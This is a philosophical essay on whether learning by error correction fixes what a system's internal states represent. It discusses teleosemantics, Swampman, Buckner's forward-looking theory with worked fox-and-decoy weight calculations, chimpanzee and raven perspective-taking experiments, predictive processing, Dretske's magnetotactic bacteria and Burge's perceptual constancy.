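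These theories all hold that history matters, but they differ on whether a peck at ash is a mistake. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes indeterminacy as a leading reason to suspect that this whole approach to explaining content may fail. For the six-step argument, the disagreement between the theories means that even a complete record of the bird's learning wouldn't settle what N represents unless we also decided which part of the record counts.

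### A learner with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a human being. Swampman walks and talks like the original and would revise his expectations in the same way, but neither evolution nor learning shaped him. If content depends on history, none of his states is about anything when he first appears, although anyone who met him would assume he had thoughts. Ryder says this is probably the most common reason for rejecting teleosemantics. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a theory based only on evolution would have a similar difficulty with language models, although training might give them functions instead.

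Ryder reports a reply that begins with a duplicate of Davidson. It is fairly uncontroversial that the duplicate has no concept of Davidson's mother, since he has never had contact with her. If every concept required such contact, he would have no concepts at all. But it is much easier to accept that thinking about a particular woman requires contact with her than that thinking about roundness requires contact with round things.

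Millikan and another teleosemanticist, David Papineau, compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. People can imagine water with a different composition, but that doesn't show such water is possible. Likewise, imagining a Swampman with thoughts may not show that one is possible. The comparison helps only if there are independent grounds for thinking content has a historical nature. Millikan's grounds are that humans belong to a species, which is a historical kind, so what is true of them need not be true of Swampman. Shea replies that if Swampman fell off a cliff, he would fall just as a human does. Some generalisations about people therefore carry over to him, and Millikan needs to explain why generalisations about content don't.

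Other philosophers try to define functions without appealing to history, usually in terms of feedback and self-regulation. Shea doubts that a simple system's present dispositions can provide a standard of success. He imagines two machines assembled by chance, one that reliably catches moving objects and one that reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so that the object glances off its hand. If reliably producing an outcome were enough to make it a success, the second machine would succeed whenever it missed. By the same standard, if damage turned the first machine into a duplicate of the second, its misses would no longer be failures.

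Shea accepts that a simple swamp system has no content at first, but he thinks this matters less than it seems, because the system acquires functions, and content with them, as soon as feedback begins to shape what it does. He compares this to memory. A newly formed Swampman only seems to remember things, but he will soon have real memories of the swamp. Shea also limits his theory to simple, unconscious processes, so he can allow that Swampman has conscious thoughts from the start.

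The six-step argument is about learners that have revised their world-models, so Swampman at his first moment is not a counterexample. A swamp duplicate of the garden bird is a harder case. Suppose the two birds live in matching gardens for a year and revise their states in exactly the same way. On a theory that derives every function from evolution, the original's states have content and the duplicate's still do not. Shea says standard teleosemantics accepts this consequence. If that consequence is right, revision is not sufficient for content. A defender of the argument therefore needs a version of teleosemantics, like Shea's, in which an individual's own learning can create functions.

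### What revision adds to a history

A bird could hatch with N already controlling its pecking and never revise anything. If its ancestors survived by eating the same insects, these theories would assign N the same content as in the garden bird, but natural selection would have fixed that content instead of learning.

Even when functions come from learning, the learning need not involve prediction error. Shea describes a machine that runs along a track and stops at a point determined by an internal setting. The setting changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a power source, and recharging then fixes the setting. From then on the machine reliably returns to the power source, and doing so is now its function. If noise alters the setting and the machine stops elsewhere, it has failed. The machine acquired this function by keeping a setting that had worked, without comparing an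 expected input with the one it received.

Learning can give a state a more specific function than evolution would. A child who claps and sees a parent smile may learn to clap in order to produce smiles, whatever clapping did for the child's ancestors. Varied learning can also narrow down what a state represents. Shea discusses animals that learn to choose the larger of two collections. If the number of items predicts the reward across many kinds of object, while total surface area does not, number better explains what they learned. In both cases, learning affects content by adding to the history of what worked.

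This makes it hard to explain why a particular revision counts as a correction. Suppose the garden bird stops pecking at ash in its second summer. It seems natural to say the bird has learned that ash is not food. But if N's content depends on what the bird can tell apart, as on Neander's theory, N used to mean "speck" and may now mean something narrower. In that case the bird has changed what N represents, and its earlier pecks at ash were not mistakes.

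On Millikan's and Shea's theories, N already represented prey or something close to it, so the earlier pecks at ash were mistakes and the bird has improved by revising its model. Those pecks would have been mistakes even if the bird had gone on pecking at ash all its life, because evolution and the meals it had already eaten had fixed what N represented.

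## Content fixed by where future correction leads

On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the garden bird's pecks at ash were mistakes whether or not it could learn to stop. Buckner would call them mistakes only because the bird's way of learning would, given enough mouthfuls of ash, have changed the state N until ash no longer activated it.

Buckner calls theories of this kind *forward-looking*. They give step 3 of the six-step argument a second reading, in which a state is right when it fits whatever further correction would lead it to track. He hopes this approach will escape the dilemma he poses for Dretske, whose theory struggles to combine determinate content with mistakes during learning. Imogen Dickie's forward-looking theory appeals to what justifies a belief, but Buckner wants one that refers only to mechanisms that psychologists and neuroscientists can study.

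### The definition

Suppose a state N currently indicates a set of features F in an environment E. According to Buckner, the content of N is the property F+ such that, if properly functioning error-correction learning revises N, the revisions are systematically likely to make N a better indicator of F+ in E.

For the garden bird, F might be "small, dark and moving", which activates N now, and F+ might be "prey". The definition mentions E because the same state could come to indicate different properties in different surroundings. "Systematically likely" excludes flukes. If a series of improbable revisions leads a state to indicate something else, Buckner says its content changes along the way. N need only become a better indicator of F+, not a perfect one.

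"Properly functioning" applies to the learning mechanism, so if a blow to the head scrambles the bird's revisions, they don't count towards where N was going. Buckner puts the phrase in brackets and says little about it. Ryder points out that recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness, so anyone who ties a state's content to good conditions must first know what the state means to say which conditions are good for it. Buckner can avoid this circle by using the same standard for every state, which is whether the mechanism reduces prediction error. But if reducing prediction error is the mechanism's function only because evolution selected it for that, the theory depends on history, and the swamp duplicate of the garden bird would again have no content, however well it learned.

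The last clause, "if it is revised at all", makes content depend on a disposition. A bird that dies before learning anything more still has a state that learning would have improved in a certain direction. A frog that can't learn to tell pellets from flies has no such disposition, so its states lack this kind of content.

### How an autoencoder revises its states

Buckner explains the theory with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a *predictive autoencoder*, a network that learns to predict its own next input. It receives signals that other brain areas have already processed, passes them through a "hidden" layer with fewer units than the input, and predicts the next set of signals. It then measures its error by comparing the prediction with the signals that actually arrive, so no teacher has to supply the right answer.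 A procedure called backpropagation adjusts the connections, from the output back towards the input, to make similar errors less likely.

Two pressures shape the hidden layer. *Predictive differentiation* makes the network's responses to two inputs less alike when the inputs lead to different outcomes. Buckner's example comes from the psychologist William James, who at first could hardly tell claret from Burgundy but came to notice slight differences in taste as he practiced predicting the labels. *Redundancy compression* leads the network to treat inputs alike if they predict the same things, because the hidden layer has too few units to store every input separately. James asked whether we would ever distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

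As a result, the hidden layer's patterns of activity form clusters, and Buckner takes each cluster to be a vehicle. One can picture a cluster's possible positions as a landscape in which height stands for prediction error. Revision tends to move the cluster downhill, so once it enters a basin, it will very probably continue towards the bottom. F+ is the property in the world that corresponds to the bottom of the nearest basin. For simple animals, Buckner says, this property is usually a natural kind, such as a species, because members of a kind reliably share many features.

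A state can therefore have its content long before learning is complete. Buckner's three-year-old daughter, seeing her first tiger, said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past discriminations did not exclude tigers. Buckner still holds that her state meant "cat", because she would predictably learn the difference once she discovered her mistake.

### A duck and a decoy

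Buckner also describes a system that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. The calculation below is a much simpler version of such a case. Suppose a young fox approaches things on a pond and predicts whether they will fly away. It uses two features, a duck's shape and quacking, and gives each a weight. Its prediction is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, where 1 means that the thing will fly and 0 means that it won't. A weight is active if its feature is present, and after each approach the fox changes every active weight by the same rule:

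change in weight = 0.5 × (what happened − what the fox predicted)

The weight on shape starts at 0.8 and the weight on quacking at 0. Decoys and ducks both have the shape, but ducks also quack and fly, while decoys do neither. The fox meets them alternately, starting with a decoy.

For the first decoy, the fox predicts 0.8 and the result is 0. The error is −0.8, so the weight on shape falls by 0.4. For the first duck, it predicts 0.4 and the result is 1. The error is 0.6, so both weights rise by 0.3.

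| After | Weight on shape | Weight on quacking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| First decoy | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| First duck | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second decoy | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Second duck | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Third decoy | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Third duck | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Tenth duck | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After the first duck, each round of a decoy and a duck reduces the weight on shape to three quarters of its previous value, and after every duck the two weights add up to 1. So the weight on shape approaches 0 and the weight on quacking approaches 1.

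At first, anything shaped like a duck activated the fox's state. But if content depends on where revision leads, the state did not mean "duck-shaped thing" even then, and the fox was mistaken when it approached the first decoy.

It is less clear what the state did mean. By the end, the fox predicts flight when something quacks, whatever its shape. On this pond ducks are the only things that quack, so the state indicates ducks and quacking things equally well. If we go by the weights alone, "quacking thing" is the more natural description, because a loudspeaker on a raft would also activate the state.

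Buckner could reply that real animals use many more features, such as feathers and smell, so a loudspeaker would violate several of their expectations at once. This helps if the pond contains loudspeakers, for example because hunters put out decoys that play recorded quacks. Our fox could never learn to tell these decoys from ducks, because both have the same two features. If it met them in turn, its prediction would keep swinging between 1 and 0. A fox that could also use smell would learn the difference, and its state would come to indicate ducks better than it indicates quacking things. Without such decoys, the revisions don't favour either candidate. The case for "duck" then rests on Buckner's further claim that the bottom of a basin corresponds to the kind of thing that makes the features occur together, and not to one of the features.

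### Cells that find what explains a correlation

One reason to prefer kinds comes from a theory that also uses prediction but relies on the past. *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder 2006) describes SINBAD, a theory of how the main cells in the brain's cortex learn. Each cell has several large branches, called dendrites, that receive signals from other cells. According to SINBAD, the dendrites adjust their connections until they all contribute equally to the cell's activity.

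Suppose one dendrite of a cell receives signals from detectors of green balls and beaks, while another receives signals from detectors of whistles and feathers. Green balls and whistles occur together only by chance, so signals from their detectors often make the dendrites' activity differ, and the connections to those detectors weaken. Beaks and feathers regularly occur together, so the connections to their detectors strengthen. The cell ends up responding to birds, the kind of thing that explains why beaks and feathers occur together. Ryder calls such a kind a *source of correlation*.

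Ryder explains how a cell gets its content by analogy with a machine that moves around, takes a mould of whatever it comes across and produces a small model of it. If it comes across the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the model represents that aeroplane and not another of the same shape, because that aeroplane was the template. Similarly, evolution designed the cortex to build models of sources of correlation, and a cell represents the source that shaped it. Ryder thinks this explains why a state can mean "bird" rather than "thing with a beak and feathers". The cortex is good at prediction because its cells interact with kinds, so kinds played a part in its evolution.

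The two theories differ if the fox moves. Suppose it learns about ducks and is then taken to an island where a different species looks, sounds and behaves exactly the same. On Ryder's theory, its state still means "duck", since ducks were the template. On Buckner's, E is now the island, and any further revision would make the state a better indicator of the island species. The content of the fox's state could therefore change before the fox had learned anything new.

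Buckner objects that Ryder's theory assigns content in order to explain how a cell's inputs came into balance in the past. He thinks past indication could explain that just as well, which would bring back the problem of choosing among the many things a state indicated. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that SINBAD can explain misrepresentation without appealing to functions. But without functions, the theory would lose Ryder's evolutionary reason for preferring kinds to their features.

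### Circularity, backwards causation and arbitrary correctness

Buckner answers three objections to his theory, one of which is that it is circular. The theory defines content by where prediction errors lead, but a prediction error is supposed to be a case in which a state fails to fit its content. Buckner accepts that this would be fatal if the learner had to compare each state with its content. But the fox only compares the flight it predicted with what happened, and that subtraction, 0 − 0.8, does not involve the concept of a duck.

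The same point answers the objection that future events would have to cause present errors. The fox computes its error from a prediction it has already made and an input it has already received, not from the weights it will end up with.

These replies work, but the theory takes for granted that the fox's inputs already carry information about shape, quacking and flight. Buckner says that such inputs have simpler contents, which come from evolution or basic associative learning. So even on his theory, revision builds new content out of content it did not create. The fox example also has the same difficulty with step 2 as the noise filter. A duck that fails to fly because of a broken wing causes a prediction error, even though the fox was right that it was a duck. Buckner claims only that a failed prediction is evidence of misrepresentation.

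Another worry is that any revision would count as correct simply because the learner made it. Buckner replies that a single revision can be mistaken. For example, after meeting the injured duck, the fox would wrongly lower the weight it gives to quacking. But incorrect revisions cause further prediction errors, so a properly functioning learner tends to undo them. Correct use depends on where revision would most probably stabilize, which depends largely on the environment.

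### Do chimpanzees represent seeing?

Buckner wants his theory to help scientists who agree about what an animal does but not about what its states represent. His main example is a dispute about chimpanzees. Some researchers think a chimpanzee can represent what another chimpanzee *sees*. Others think it represents only the other chimpanzee's *line of gaze*, a line from the eyes or head to the first opaque object in its path.

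In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that contained two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and easily reach. In the most important test, one piece lay in the open and the other behind an opaque barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate entered slightly before the dominant, so it couldn't simply react to the dominant's choice.

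Ten chimpanzees formed 27 pairs, and nine of them served as subordinates. Call (2001) reports in *Chimpanzee social cognition* that the subordinates took significantly more of the hidden food than of the visible food (P < 0.01, n = 8). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than once in a hundred times. The preference disappeared when the experimenters used a transparent barrier instead (n = 10).

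The results with the transparent barrier show that subordinates did not simply prefer food near barriers. They don't settle the dispute, because a line of gaze also passes through a transparent barrier and stops at an opaque one.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested 33 pairs of chimpanzees with food that was always hidden from the dominant's view. They varied whether the dominant had watched an experimenter put it there. Subordinates took more food when the dominant had not watched, or when the food had moved since the dominant last saw it. The dominant's present line of gaze can't explain this difference, but a sceptic could say that subordinates remember past lines of gaze. When subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen an experimenter hide, they showed no consistent preference.

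Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) questioned the original result in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, which reports eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. Their subordinates also ended up with more hidden food. However, a subordinate can get the hidden piece without reasoning about what anyone saw if the dominant takes the visible piece and leaves. The piece the subordinate goes for first is better evidence. In the original study, two experimenters agreed on this after each trial, without video. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded which piece the animal first reached for or touched, and found no reliable preference for hidden food. Even the animals that tended to approach the hidden piece first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view.

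In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference again, but it depended on the space in which the animals competed. Krachun (2009) mentions another study in which chimpanzees more often stole food from a human competitor when an opaque barrier hid their approach.

Buckner suggests testing whether an animal can learn a *new* sign of seeing that doesn't involve gaze, because he argues that more experiments in which the animal can use gaze cues won't end the dispute. Karg (2015) describes a study in which some infants tried opaque blindfolds and others tried trick blindfolds that they could see through when they held them close. An experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. Infants who had tried the opaque kind were less likely to follow her gaze. Both groups could observe which way she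 turned, so the difference came from their own experience of the blindfolds.

Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber ran a similar test on ravens. Ravens guard the food they hide more carefully when another raven is watching. The researchers first let ravens watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then let them steal it. Later, the ravens hid food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They had never hidden food near a peephole before and could see no other raven, but they behaved as they did when one was visibly watching.

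This is good evidence that the ravens were not relying on a fixed list of gaze cues. Buckner goes further and says they represented seeing even before they knew about peepholes. A sceptic could say instead that peephole training gave them a new, broader category. The experiment shows what the ravens did after training, and only the forward-looking theory implies that their earlier states had the same content. The new category might also be something spatial, such as a clear path between the food and a place where another raven could be.

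### A fox that stops looking

A reviewer of Buckner's paper asked whether the child's "kitty" state might just as well come to indicate tigers. Buckner replies that the content depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely. If two revisions are about equally likely, learning may split the state into two. This reply handles unlikely outcomes and evenly balanced ones, but not learners that stop improving.

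Suppose the fox wants live prey, so it approaches something only if it predicts flight at 0.5 or more. The weights again start at 0.8 and 0. If it meets a decoy first, the weight on shape falls to 0.4. It then sees a duck, predicts 0.4 and stays away. It will never approach a duck or a decoy again, so the weights will stay where they are. If it had met a duck first, the weights would have become 0.9 and 0.1, and after a few more encounters they would have settled at about 0.38 and 0.62. The fox would then have approached ducks and ignored decoys.

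The fox that met the decoy first has made a bad revision, even though its learning rule worked as usual. Buckner's reply about arbitrary correctness relies on bad revisions producing further errors, but this fox no longer does anything that would reveal an error. If foxes on this pond usually met a decoy first, the most likely stable outcome would be a state that responds only to shape. The theory would then seem to imply that the state meant "duck-shaped thing" from the start, and so that the fox made no mistake about the decoy.

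One could answer that we should consider what the fox would learn if it kept approaching things, but we seem to have no reason to choose that condition unless we already think its state is about ducks. Saul Kripke raised a related objection to theories that explain meaning by what people would do under ideal conditions. The answer also conflicts with Buckner's aim of basing content on an animal's own capacities rather than on a theorist's idealisation.

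### One state on different ponds

Now let the fox approach everything, and start it with the same weights on three different ponds.

| What the pond contains | Final weight on shape | Final weight on quacking |
|---|---|---|
| Quacking ducks and silent decoys | 0 | 1 |
| Quacking ducks only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Quacking ducks and silent ducks | 1 | 0 |

On the first pond the fox comes to rely on quacking, and on the third it comes to rely on shape. If content depends on where revision leads, the fox's state may differ in content from pond to pond before the fox has met anything there. The six-step argument allows this, because it requires only that learners who revise alike in matching surroundings have states with the same content. But we do have to say how far the surroundings extend. If the nearest decoy is on a lake ten miles away, or won't arrive until next spring, Buckner's definition doesn't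 settle whether the decoy belongs to E.

At the second pond, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 after one duck. Every later prediction is correct, so the fox will never revise the weights. Under Buckner's final clause, which is meant to cover states like this one, we ask what the state would become if learning did revise it.

On the first pond, that question has an answer. Only the weights 0 and 1 predict both ducks and decoys correctly, so if some accident altered the weights, learning would restore them. On the second pond, any two weights that add up to 1 predict every duck correctly. If an accident changed the weights to 0.5 and 0.1, the next duck would take them to 0.7 and 0.3, and they would stay there. In the landscape, the first pond is a basin with a single lowest point, while the second is a valley with a flat floor. If we added something new to the second pond, the result would depend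 on what we added, since silent decoys would push the fox towards relying on quacking and silent ducks would push it towards relying on shape.

A reviewer also commented that theories that explain past success, such as Ryder's and Shea's, might handle unrevised states better. Buckner disagrees. He thinks that if an animal could not improve even after strong evidence of error, we should not assign it a content beyond what it can tell apart. That is reasonable for the frog, but the fox on the second pond *can* learn, and has stopped only because its predictions are all correct. With a theory that looks to the past, we can at least say that ducks, not recordings or decoys, trained the fox.

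## External objects or the system's own inputs

Ducks affected the fox's learning only through the light and sound that reached its eyes and ears. The fox compared its predictions with these inputs rather than with the ducks themselves, as every learner that computes its own errors must. According to step 4 of the six-step argument, learning makes the correctness of a state depend on something outside the system. The rival view is that the state is about the system's inputs.

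The robot's map entry of 4.0 could mean "a charging post stands 4.0 m ahead" or "the range sensor will read 4.0 m". If the sensor then reads 4.6, the prediction error is 0.6 m and the robot makes the same revision on either interpretation. This is true of every later reading too, so even a complete record of the robot's corrections would not support one interpretation over the other.

The robot's movement rules out the second proposal as it stands. When the robot drives 1 m towards the post, it predicts a reading of 3.0 m without changing its map, because it subtracts its own position from the post's stored position. But a defender of proximal content can propose a longer content, such as "the sensor will read 4.0 m from here, 3.0 m from one metre further on, and so on". This fits the same corrections as "post" does. Step 4 therefore needs a reason to say that the entry is about the object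 producing these readings rather than the pattern in them.

### Predictive processing

The difficulty is sharpest for *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and reduces its prediction error over the long run. The brain can do this by revising its model or by acting so that the input matches the prediction. The model is *generative*, meaning it can produce inputs of the kind the system receives. Its high levels track things that change slowly, such as the weather, and its low levels track fast changes at the senses. Predictions travel down the levels and errors travel up. Each level above the lowest predicts only the activity of the level beneath it, so most of the brain never deals directly with sensory input, let alone with objects.

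Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, describe the update for one hidden cause and one input. ("Hidden" means only that the system receives the effects of the cause and not the cause itself.) The system has an estimate, m, with a precision πp, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. An input, e, arrives with a precision πl. Then:

new m = m + [πl / (πp + πl)] × (e − m)

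This is the robot's earlier rule, with the fixed number k replaced by a ratio that depends on how reliable the current entry and the new input are. Suppose the entry of 4.0 m has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, which gives a precision of 25, and the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, which gives a precision of 100. The ratio is 100/125, or 0.8, so a reading of 4.6 m moves the entry to 4.48 m. If dust raises the sensor's standard deviation to 0.4 m and the robot allows for this, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the same reading moves the entry only to 4.12 m.

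In this simplest case, m is both the estimate of the cause and the predicted input, so nothing in the calculation could make m about the cause rather than the input.

In a richer model, the same error can lead to a large or small revision, depending on the cause to which the model attributes it. In an example from Kiefer and Hohwy, a listener locates a dog by its bark. After many barks from the pen, the estimate is so precise that new errors hardly change it, and the listener fails to notice when the dog goes for a walk. A model that also represents the dog's owner can give errors more weight when the owner is around. It can give them less weight during rush hour, when traffic makes barks harder to locate, even though the sounds may be partly indistinguishable from those of a dog on the move.

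That is some reason to describe the model in terms of dogs and traffic rather than sounds. It isn't decisive, because the system also learned about the owner from its inputs, and someone who insists that the model represents only those inputs can treat "owner" as a label for a longer-lasting pattern in them.

### Evidence from behind a boundary

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, holds that a brain of this kind infers the causes of its input from behind an "evidentiary boundary". He adapts an example in which you see a footprint in the snow and conclude that a burglar was there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. If someone suggests that hoaxers made the print, you can't appeal to the burglar to rule them out. You need independent evidence, perhaps a broken lock. The brain as a whole can never get independent evidence,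 because everything it could use is more sensory input.

Hohwy's argument is about evidence, however, while step 4 is about content. The burglar hypothesis is about a burglar even if the footprint is the only evidence you will ever have. So the boundary doesn't show that the brain's states are about its inputs, and Hohwy doesn't claim that they are. But the example can't show that they are about external causes either, because the person at the window could already think about burglars.

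Philosophers also disagree about where the boundary between the system and the world lies. In later work, Hohwy locates it with a *Markov blanket*, the set of variables in a network of causes that separates the inside from the outside. Someone who knew the blanket's states could predict what happens inside without knowing anything more about the outside. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that for living agents this boundary is neither unique nor fixed. If he is right, the proximal view is also indeterminate, because "the system's inputs" could be light at the retina, signals in the optic nerve or, for a blind person with a cane, contacts at the cane's tip.

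It is also doubtful how much the mathematics can settle. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that when theorists draw new philosophical conclusions from Markov blankets, those conclusions depend mostly on additional premises. Even Friston, who developed the mathematical framework, says in *The Physics of 'As If'* only that it looks "as if" the brain is using a model of how its inputs were caused to make sense of them.

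### Measuring the distance from the facts

Kiefer and Hohwy try to say what it is for a generative model to be wrong about the world. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and c over the same possibilities:

KL(p‖c) = sum of p × log(p / c)

This divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Kiefer and Hohwy use it to define two kinds of misrepresentation. *Internal* misrepresentation is the divergence between the system's quick estimate, q, and the probabilities that exact reasoning with its own model would give, p. *External* misrepresentation is the divergence between p and the probabilities that the actual causes determine, c.

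Suppose the sensor reads 4.6 and the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "the post has moved" and 0.1 to "the sensor is dusty". Exact reasoning with its model would give the same figures, so internal misrepresentation is 0. But suppose that when the sensor gives this reading, the post has in fact moved only 20% of the time, and dust is to blame otherwise. With natural logarithms, external misrepresentation is:

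0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

The robot has made the best use of a bad model. The system has access only to the internal measure, but Kiefer and Hohwy expect that measure to track the external one over time, because the world produces the inputs the system learns from.

They concede that two very different networks of causes could in principle yield the same inputs, though they think the chance of this is negligible in real cases. They may well be right, but that doesn't rule out the interpretation that the model represents the system's sensor readings rather than external objects. This interpretation doesn't depend on a second, coincidentally similar world, because sensor readings are always on the causal path from the objects to the model.

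Using the external measure to support step 4 raises a further problem. To compute the measure, we had to match the model's "post has moved" with actual movements of the post. If we had matched it with a certain pattern in the readings instead, c would have been different, and so would the verdict. So we can use the measure to find out how wrong the model is only once we know what its parts are about.

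For Kiefer and Hohwy, a part of the model gets its content from its role in the whole, not from the measure, and the whole represents by sharing a structure with what it represents. The model primarily represents a hypothetical world. They point out that we can imagine a city and plan routes through it even though the city doesn't exist. Perception and action are a special case, in which the model represents the physical surroundings and one can compare the hypothetical world with the real one. This account explains how a model can be about more than its present inputs, but it does less to explain why the special case holds, that is, why the accuracy of the robot's model should depend on the aisle.

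### Maps, keys and detectors

Gładziejewski's answer starts from maps. He argues that a generative model does the same work for a brain as a street map does for a visitor, and so deserves to count as a representation. A map meets four conditions:

- The relations among its parts match relations among the things it represents.
- It guides its user's actions, which succeed because of this match.
- It can do so when the things are out of reach, as when someone plans a trip from home.
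- It lets its user detect errors, usually when an action fails.

He thinks all four are necessary. A key has to match its lock, but nobody supposes that it represents the lock.

The second condition is the most useful for step 4. Suppose a fault adds 0.6 m to every reading of the robot's sensor. The robot learns a map on which the post stands 4.6 m ahead, and this map predicts every reading perfectly. If the entry were about the readings, it would be right. But when the robot drives 4.6 m to reach a post that stands 4.0 m away, it hits the post. Successful docking depends on a match with the aisle, and a match with the readings is no substitute. This supports distal content, although the support comes from what the map is used for and not from the way the robot revises it. (Structure alone wouldn't do, if only because of Max Newman's objection that a bare structure fits almost any collection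 with enough members.)

Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, argues that generative models are not representations. He first objects that nobody has shown that they meet the first condition. Researchers can draw a model as a diagram of causes that may match the world, but the physical machinery itself has to match, and in a trained network a single connection may help handle dogs, owners and traffic alike. Facchin examines several attempts to establish the match and concludes that each either fails or gives up one of the other conditions.

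Facchin's second charge is that the four conditions are too weak, because some mere detectors meet all of them. A detector is a mechanism that a specific stimulus sets off and that triggers a specific effect. If it is only a link in a causal chain, meeting the conditions doesn't make something a representation. Facchin then examines a simple network that steers robots, and finds that neither the network as a whole nor its activity or connections represent anything. He describes such models as control structures that give an agent its sensorimotor skills.

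One can accept the comparison with detectors and draw the opposite conclusion. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, argues that many detectors are genuine representations because treating them that way helps explain behaviour, guides research and leaves room for misrepresentation. The first charge is also weaker against our robot, which stores an explicit map with separate entries, than against a brain or a trained network. But if Facchin is right about brains, the best-known theory of revising learners does not support step 4, because states without content are about neither objects nor inputs.

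### Bacteria and magnets

In a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, Dretske discussed marine bacteria for which oxygen is toxic. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that swim along it move away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. A bar magnet held over them can make them swim upwards and die.

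One could say that the magnetosome misrepresented the direction of safe water, or equally that it correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field, which did not point toward safe water that day. Dretske accepted that nothing in the bacterium rules out the second description. The bacterium can detect safe water only through magnetism, just as the simplest robot can detect the post only through one sensor.

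A second way of detecting the post helps a little. Suppose the robot can also recognise a post with a camera, and either the camera or the range sensor can activate the same state, P. Then P doesn't mean "an echo of this kind", since P is sometimes active without one. It could still mean "an echo of this kind or an image of that kind". To rule this out, Dretske turned to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. The robot might discover that posts hum, and later that they warm the air nearby. There is then no fixed list of inputs that activate P. The post is what all these ways of detecting it have in common, so if P has a content that stays the same while the robot learns, that content has to be the post.

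Revision matters to this argument because learning keeps the list open. The argument also suggests why a system with a single kind of input, such as a language model that receives only text, is a harder case.

The "if" is the weak point because the list is finite at any given moment. A critic can say that P's content grows with the list, so that the robot changed what P means when it learned about the hum. Dretske's argument also leaves out a common factor. The robot adopts the hum as a sign because humming things turn out to supply current when it plugs in, and the current is another input. P might therefore mean "current will register at the plug", whatever the route.

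Predictive processing offers a reply to the last point. A system that estimates the precision of every input can learn to give less weight to any of them, including the plug. If the plug registers current but the battery keeps running down, the robot can infer that the plug's meter is faulty. No single input is then the standard for correcting all the others. A defender of proximal content has to appeal instead to the inputs taken together, with a content like "my inputs will on the whole be as though a post were there". Nothing in the robot's interactions with the warehouse rules out that content, but it is odd to attribute it, because the robot has no separate use for the difference between its inputs being as though a post were there and a post being there.

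### Constancy without correction

In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, the philosopher Tyler Burge gives a different argument for distal content. He starts from *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to perceive something as having the same size, shape or colour even when the stimulation from it changes.

Suppose a man 1.8 m tall walks away from you. The height of his image on your retina is roughly proportional to his height divided by his distance. At 3 m the ratio is 0.6, and at 6 m it is 0.3. The image has halved, but he doesn't seem to shrink. A visual system can achieve this by combining the ratio with an estimate of distance:

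0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8

The ratio alone could not determine his height, since a child 0.9 m tall who stands 3 m away also gives 0.3. The system's output tracks the man rather than his image. Burge concludes that such a system already represents bodies and their properties, and that vision science has to describe it in those terms. When an organism's responses simply follow the stimulation, as the bacteria's do, he calls this sensory registration rather than representation.

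None of this requires the animal to detect an error or revise anything. A spider whose visual system allowed for distance from birth, and never changed, would still represent the size of its prey. If Burge is right, revision is not necessary for distal content. (He also denies that a perceiver has to be committed to any norms.) This doesn't refute the six-step argument, which claims only that revision is sufficient, but it does suggest that step 4 attributes distal content to the wrong thing. The robot's entry for the post stays the same while the readings fall from 4.0 to 3.0 to 2.0, because the robot allows for its own position. It would do that just as well with a factory-installed map that it never revised. A learner with one estimate and one input, on the other hand, can keep revising without ever separating an object from its effects. Distal content depends on that separation, whether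 or not learning produced it.

Many systems compensate for changes in their input, though, and not all of them seem to perceive. A kitchen scale that subtracts the weight of the bowl gives the same figure for the flour in any bowl, even though the force on its sensor varies. Burge needs to exclude the scale, but he doesn't define constancy without appealing to representation. He thinks no such definition is needed, because he takes perceptual psychology to have already justified the notion of representation. Constancy is therefore a good sign of distal content, but it doesn't give anyone who hoped to explain aboutness through correction an account of where that content comes from.

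### A warehouse that isn't there

Suppose engineers connect the robot's software to a simulator on its first day. The simulator stores each post's position as a number, calculates what a range sensor would read and sends the result to the software. When the software sends a drive command, the simulator changes the robot's simulated position. The software builds a map, corrects it and "docks". A second robot learns in the real warehouse for a month before engineers secretly connect its software to the same simulator.

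| View | Entry of the robot simulated from the start | Entry of the robot that the engineers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Hohwy | Whatever plays the post's role, now a stored number | The same |
| Kiefer and Hohwy | Part of a hypothetical world, to compare with the simulator | The same |
| Dretske, many routes | The stored number | The post |
| Buckner | The stored number | The post, then the stored number |
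| Burge | Not a post, and perhaps nothing | The post |
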